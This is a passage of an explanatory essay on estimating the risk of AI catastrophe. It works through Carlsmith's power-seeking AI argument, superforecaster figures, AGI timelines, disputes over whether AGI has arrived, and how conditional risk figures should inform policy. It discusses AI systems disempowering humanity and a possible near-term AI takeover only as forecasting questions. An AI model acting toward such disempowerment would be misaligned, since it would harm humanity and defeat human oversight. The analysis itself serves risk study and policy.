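Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. The superforecasters' median probability that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe was only 40%. Carlsmith saw this as largely a question of ethics, which made him less inclined to defer to them. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would more than double the product of their medians without changing any prediction about what AI will do.

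That product is only 0.2%, well below the superforecasters' overall estimate of 1%. When they first answered alone, the product of their medians was 0.9%, above their median overall estimate of 0.3%. The group grew between the two rounds, and a product of medians need not equal the median of the individual products, so neither product is a reliable guide to what a typical superforecaster believed.

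### APS systems or AGI

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI. Their median probability that it would exist was 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They gave APS systems twice the probability of AGI by 2070.

Carlsmith remarked that an 80% chance of APS systems being feasible by 2070 is technically compatible with a 40% chance of AGI existing by then, because the thresholds differ, but he questioned whether the differences justify such a large gap. Someone who held both views would have to think there is at least a 40% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 without AGI existing. This could include futures where developers are able to build AGI but choose not to, since the AGI estimate is about whether AGI will exist rather than whether it will be feasible.

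Nathan Young, who summarized Carlsmith's report, instead thought APS systems were much more advanced than AGI as Metaculus defined it. That definition required AI to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, score 90% on sets of expert tasks and interview problems, and have general robotic abilities. Metaculus's forecast for AGI was 2032 when Young wrote, and he was not surprised that Carlsmith was less confident about APS systems by 2070.

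Both views can be right, because "AGI" does not mean the same thing in each comparison. Metaculus's definition requires robotic skills but not outperforming the best humans. An APS system can lack robotic skills, but it must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Young described these tasks as a range that includes science, strategy and persuasion, which makes the requirement sound demanding. A reader who thinks excellence at hacking alone is enough would consider it much easier to meet.

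One superforecaster answered the questions twice, using a different definition of "strategic awareness" each time. This was a small, direct test of how the definition affects the forecast, but Carlsmith's public spreadsheet includes only the average of the two sets of answers, because including both would have distorted the median.

The superforecasters also estimated the risk that loss of control of AGI would cause human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's future potential by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070. Their median was 6%. Multiplying that by their 40% chance of AGI gives

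40% × 6% = 2.4%

This 2.4% is more than twice the 1% they gave for catastrophe through Carlsmith's chain, but the two estimates differ in much more than the conditioning event. The AGI question allows another 130 years for the catastrophe and covers any loss of control that ruins humanity's future, while the chain requires all six premises to be true. They also estimated the risk from AGI in a single step. On the other hand, the 2.4% leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070. If the same 6% applied to all AGI arriving by 2100, the result would be 3.6%.

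Conditioning on AGI can explain only part of the difference. Someone who gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 40% chance of AGI by then can give the same catastrophe by 2070 at most a 2.5% chance (1% / 40%) given AGI. If that person also answered 6%, at least the increase from 2.5% to 6% would have to come from the longer period, the broader outcome or the way the question was asked.

### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

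Soares objected that splitting an argument into many steps tends to make the final probability too low. People often avoid very high probabilities because they sound overconfident. If they answer about 50% at every step, three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that the estimate mostly reflected the method.

People may not fully take the earlier premises into account when they estimate a later one. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. Each of three bad steps has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Before any of them happens, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%.

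The correct probability of all three steps is 36.5%, because the first bad step is strong evidence that the world is careless. The second step then has an 82% chance, and the third has an 89% chance if both earlier steps have happened. Someone who kept answering 50% for each step would also get the conditional figures wrong, putting the risk of the other two steps given the first at 25% instead of 73%.

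Soares tested this on himself by giving quick answers to all six of Carlsmith's premises. His answers multiplied to 69%, compared with 77% for the three-premise version. He thought even 77% was probably too low.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many things to go a particular way. The chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them is tiny, and treating it as a single event would hide why. He thought a good argument should state any common cause behind its premises. He also doubted that all his premises shared one, because the difficulty of alignment has little to do with how soon APS systems arrive.

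Carlsmith had also tried shorter versions and versions about survival instead of catastrophe, and got about the same result. This is weak evidence, as he partly admitted, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

Soares argued that the survival versions don't address the problem. In Carlsmith's versions, humanity survives if any one of several things goes right, so answering 50% at each of six steps gives a 98% chance of survival. Soares suggested an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, for example if a mediocre research community solved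 an easy version of the problem.

Lifland's related complaint was that the chain led people to ask whether a particular AI system would disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world would reach a state where nobody deploys such a system. With many developers, it might take only one careless company or government to deploy one, which could justify very high probabilities of catastrophe. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state was important, but thought a broader focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI that does what they want.

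Because of this debate, Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether the product of their premise probabilities was significantly higher or lower than the probability they would have given directly. In the first round, most of their overall estimates were close to their products, but a few were far higher. One superforecaster gave an overall risk of 15% with a product of 0.4%, and another gave 5% with a product of 0.007%. A third gave an overall risk of 12%, lower than their product of 16%.

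The large upward differences fit Soares's objection, but those forecasters may also have been counting catastrophes that the chain leaves out. Kokotajlo's answers are ambiguous in the same way. His premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. His chain estimate could be sound if the 21-point gap comes from catastrophes outside the chain. The gap could also come from premises he rated too low, in which case his conditional figures for the chain are too low as well.

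## When the event is near, has arrived or can be prevented

Carlsmith gave APS systems a 65% chance of becoming feasible by 2070, so his overall risk estimate of 5% is clearly lower than his 8% estimate given feasibility. If he had been 99% sure of feasibility, the two estimates would have been almost equal. By late 2026 some forecasters expected extremely capable AI within a year or two, and a few prominent people believed that AGI already existed.

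### Why the two figures converge

Subtracting the overall risk from the conditional risk gives

P(C|E) − P(C) = P(not E) × [P(C|E) − P(C|not E)]

This follows from the law of total probability. The difference in brackets can't be larger than 100 percentage points, so the two figures can never be further apart than the chance that the event doesn't happen. Take the forecaster who puts the risk at 20% with the event and 2% without it:

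| Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Overall risk | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 11% | 9 |
| 80% | 20% | 16.4% | 3.6 |
| 95% | 20% | 19.1% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 20% | 19.8% | 0.2 |

The choice of deadline also matters less when AGI is expected soon. Suppose someone gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2035, 97% by 2070 and 98% by 2100. If AGI arrives by 2100, she thinks there is about a 99% chance that it arrives by 2070. Changing the deadline from 2100 to 2070 can therefore shift her probability of catastrophe, conditional on AGI arriving by the deadline, by only about one percentage point. For someone who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2070 and 60% by 2100, the same change could shift it by up to 67 points.

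As an early arrival of AGI becomes more certain, the overall risk approaches the risk given early arrival, which may be higher than the risk given AGI at any date. Lifland's 2022 estimates put the risk at about 61% if AGI arrives before 2030 and 50.5% overall. If he became certain that AGI would arrive before 2030 but kept the same views about its danger, his overall estimate would rise to about 61%.

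### Forecasts for the next few years

Lifland is now one of the forecasters who expect very powerful AI soon. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, use two thresholds in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
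- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The update also describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which sounds less demanding because it leaves out physical jobs.

In November 2026 everyone who wrote the update thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The group's simple extrapolations put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028.

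For someone with these views, the condition "TED-AI by 2070" excludes few futures, but "TED-AI before 2028" may exclude half of them. Her estimate of catastrophe risk given TED-AI before 2028 could therefore be very different from her overall estimate.

The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance before 2028 on that assumption, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2027. Without the assumption, her probability falls to 35%. An event can therefore look close in a published forecast and still be quite avoidable.

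Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of a less demanding event, "minimal AGI", at 50% by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg expected "full AGI" three to six years later. It would cover the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies.

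If minimal AGI by 2028 has a 50% chance, the risk given that event could still differ from the overall risk by up to 50 percentage points. Someone with Legg's expectations might be almost sure that minimal AGI will arrive by 2035 but unsure whether full AGI will. Conditioning on minimal AGI by 2035 would then change their risk estimate little, while conditioning on full AGI by 2035 could change it a lot.

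### A survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. These estimates are unconditional and cover catastrophes from any cause, not only AI.

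Respondents also gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing. The survey defined AGI as one or more AI systems that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counted as fully automatable if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. As in the AI Impacts surveys, respondents were to consider feasibility, not adoption. The median year was 2033, and every answer fell between 2027 and 2045.

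The survey didn't ask for the chance of AGI by 2100, but people who expect it so soon probably consider it very likely by then. Take a respondent who puts the overall risk at the median of 25%. The earlier limits on conditional figures then show how much her estimate could change under different events, with an assumed chance for each:

| Event by 2100 | Assumed chance | Possible risk given the event |
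|---|---|---|
| AI can do more than 90% of 2025 jobs | 95% | 21% to 26% |
| AI can do every job | 80% | 6% to 31% |
| World GDP passes 115% of its previous peak within a year | 50% | 0% to 50% |

Her conditional and unconditional figures are nearly the same for AGI as the survey defines it, but not necessarily for full automation or explosive growth. They would be even closer for AI that can do only office work. Several respondents said they gave later dates because of physical jobs, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

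These leaders are not a neutral sample, since people who think existential risk is remote rarely choose careers in preventing it. They also interpret "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

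### Disputes over whether AGI has arrived

Some people already put the chance of AGI at 100%. No major lab claimed in 2025 to have developed it, according to the resolution of Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* In February 2026 an article in Nature argued that AI already had human-level intelligence, and a trader cited it in the comments on *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, a question on the betting site Manifold.

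OpenAI came close to claiming that it had reached AGI when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed it had, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived.

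Others disagreed or avoided the question. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term (吴, 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, "When has AGI really arrived?"). ARC Prize, which ran one of Astra's most prominent tests, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said AGI, by which he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, was two to three years away (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*).

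AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. OpenAI's charter does define AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). People can still disagree about what counts as "most" work and how much help a system may have.

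People who agree on Astra's test results can still disagree about whether it is AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, which places AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. On AutomationBench, which 吴 considers closer to real office work, it scored 41.4%. Someone who thinks AGI means learning quickly in new situations could call Astra AGI, while someone who thinks it means replacing office workers could say it falls well short.

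Forecasting sites have to settle such disputes to resolve their questions. Manifold's markets on AGI before 2024 and before 2025 both resolved to "no", according to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* But the markets' creator had deleted their account, so the site's moderators had to choose a definition for the later ones. One moderator compared a very demanding Turing test with a "drop-in remote worker", meaning AI that can take over a remote employee's job, and expected the remote worker to be harder to achieve. The moderator thought many traders had bet on "no" because they believed passing a Turing test wouldn't be enough.

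Metaculus has separate questions for the first "weakly general" AI and the first general AI. In mid-2026 both were still open, with median dates of September 2027 and November 2030 respectively. A prediction market described in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* uses no definition of AGI and resolves to "yes" if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that the company has created AGI.

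Announcing AGI is different from achieving it, because a company can announce it too early or build it in secret. Multiplying that market's price by someone's estimate of the risk given AGI would therefore combine the probability of an announcement with the risk from AGI itself.

### When the condition is already true

Suppose two people both put the risk of catastrophe given AGI at 10%. One believes that Astra is AGI, so her 10% is also her overall risk. The other thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving and puts the risk without it at 1%, which makes his overall risk 5.5%. Her overall estimate is almost twice his, even though they give the same estimate conditional on AGI.

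Once someone thinks AGI has already arrived, her probability of catastrophe "given AGI" is the same as her unconditional probability, because the condition no longer excludes any futures. To give a useful conditional estimate, she has to choose a stricter event, such as superintelligence. If she puts the overall risk at 10%, the chance of superintelligence at 50% and the risk without it at 1%, her estimates imply a 19% risk given superintelligence (0.5 × 19% + 0.5 × 1% = 10%).

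She also can't assume that an estimate she made before AGI arrived still holds. A conditional estimate averages over the many ways the event could happen, and once it happens, she learns which one occurred. Suppose that in 2022 she thought AGI was equally likely to be a system that quickly became superintelligent, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, or an uneven one that struggled with ordinary office work, with a 4% risk. Her estimate given AGI was therefore 17%. If she now decides that AGI has arrived in the uneven form, the estimate that applies is 4%, which includes the danger from whatever people build next. She may also have learned other things since 2022 that change this estimate.

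Some older estimates remain conditional even for people who agree with Brockman. Beckstead's 15% assumed an AGI that changes the world as much as cheap AI able to do every human job would. Astra's release did not change the world that much, so his condition had not been met.

### Observing AGI and choosing to build it

The risk given AGI is the risk to expect after learning that AGI will arrive. It doesn't directly measure how much risk building AGI would add or preventing it would remove, because the worlds where AGI is built may differ from the others in ways that matter for safety.

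Suppose half of 1,000 futures are careless, with companies and countries racing each other and ignoring warnings, and the other half are cautious:

| Kind of world | Futures | Futures that build AGI | Risk with AGI | Risk without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 500 | 450 | 30% | 10% |
| Cautious | 500 | 150 | 6% | 2% |

Catastrophe occurs in 144 of the 600 futures with AGI, so the risk given AGI is 24%. It occurs in 12 of the 400 futures without AGI, so the risk given no AGI is 3%. The difference of 21 percentage points is not necessarily the amount of risk that building AGI adds.

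That conclusion is wrong because most of the futures without AGI are cautious and would be fairly safe anyway. If something had prevented AGI in the 600 futures that built it, leaving everything else the same, 48 of them, or 8%, would still have ended in catastrophe. Building AGI therefore added 16 percentage points to the risk in those futures. The other five points of the apparent effect come from carelessness, which makes people more likely to build AGI and also makes the world more dangerous even without it.

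The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction. P(C|E) is the probability of catastrophe given that we observe the event, and P(C|do(E)) is the probability if someone makes the event happen, regardless of what would otherwise have caused or prevented it. In this example, P(C|AGI) is 24% and P(C|do(AGI)) is 18%. The second is lower because it covers all 1,000 futures, including the 350 cautious ones in which people would otherwise have refrained from building AGI.

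The probability of catastrophe given AGI can also understate the risk of choosing to build it. If people built AGI only after proving that it was safe, that probability might be 1%. A company that built AGI without the proof would face a much higher risk, so it would be dangerous for the company to use the 1% to justify going ahead, even though the forecast was accurate.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

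*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a conditional claim as its title. "It" is artificial superintelligence. The title implies almost no chance of survival if someone builds it, but doesn't indicate how likely that is to happen.

Suppose a reader is 95% confident in the claim that building superintelligence would be fatal, gives it a 60% chance of being built, and puts the risk without it at 1%. Her overall risk is about 57%. If a treaty cut the chance of it being built to 10%, her overall risk would also fall to about 10%, though her confidence in the claim would not change. Soares's own 2021 answers to Carlsmith had a similar structure, with a 90% risk given feasible APS systems and 77% overall.

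The word "anyone" also implies that a careful builder would be no safer than a careless one. If superintelligence carries a 95% risk of catastrophe in both careless and cautious worlds, the risk is 95% whether we condition on learning that superintelligence will arrive or on deciding to build it. People who think safety depends on the builder can't assume the two probabilities are equal.

### Policy as the condition

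Soares presented the book's argument at Harvard on March 11, 2026, and the audience answered a survey before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted the question about extinction or severe disempowerment that AI Impacts had asked AI researchers in 2023. They added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention".

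Respondents chose from seven ranges. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer was 40 to 60% before the event and 60 to 80% afterwards. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The AI researchers, who answered without the added assumption, had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

The assumption can't easily explain that gap. Someone who put the risk at 50.5% if nobody interferes and 16.2% overall could give at most a 32% chance (16.2 / 50.5) that companies proceed unimpeded, and could go that high only if they thought intervention would remove all the risk. Kestin and Soares mention several other likely reasons, including the different populations, more than two years of AI progress between the surveys, and an audience that had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone. They didn't ask anyone to answer without the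 assumption, so the survey can't show how much difference it made.

The talk itself may have influenced newcomers more than experts. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answer afterwards and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their answer and two lowered it. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

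The Harvard question assumes that governments don't stop or heavily restrict AI progress, but it doesn't assume that any particular technology arrives. It therefore includes futures where progress stalls by itself or companies slow down voluntarily. The AI Futures Project's assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown rules out voluntary pauses too, so estimates under the two assumptions needn't match.

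A high answer to a question like this is partly an argument for changing the condition. Someone who estimates a 70% risk if companies proceed unimpeded, a 20% risk if governments intervene, and a 50% chance of intervention puts the overall risk at 45%. If her 70% estimate helps to persuade governments to act and humanity survives, that wouldn't show the estimate was wrong, because it applied only if companies proceeded unimpeded.

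Christiano recently gave a similar warning. Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that he predicts AI is on pace for very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and that he calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. "On pace" describes the current course, which the pause is meant to change.

### Which figure suits which decision

The overall risk is the right figure for deciding how much attention AI deserves compared with pandemics or nuclear war, because that decision has to account for the possibility that dangerous AI never arrives. In the example with careless and cautious worlds, the overall risk is 15.6%.

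A team designing safety measures for AGI needs the 24% risk conditional on AGI, because its work matters only if AGI arrives. To compare its work with other projects, it also has to multiply by the 60% chance of AGI. For example, halving the conditional risk would lower the overall risk by 7.2 percentage points.

A government considering a ban needs to know what would happen in the same world with and without it. If the ban halved the chance of AGI in both kinds of world and changed nothing else, the overall risk would fall from 15.6% to 10.8%. If the government used the conditional figures of 24% and 3% instead, it would expect a fall to 9.3% and overestimate the benefit by nearly a third.

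A single company that stops has less influence, because its competitors may continue. In a careless world, where AGI adds 20 points to the risk of catastrophe, if the company's withdrawal lowers the chance of AGI from 90% to 86%, it reduces the risk by 0.8 points (4% of 20). The company might achieve more by persuading its competitors to stop too.

Governments can also try to change how people build AGI. In this example, a complete ban that left half the worlds careless would leave an overall risk of 6%. Making the careless worlds behave like the cautious ones would reduce it to 3.2%, even though people would still build AGI in 30% of all futures. The ranking depends on these invented numbers, but even with real numbers, the risk given AGI would not be enough to rank the policies.
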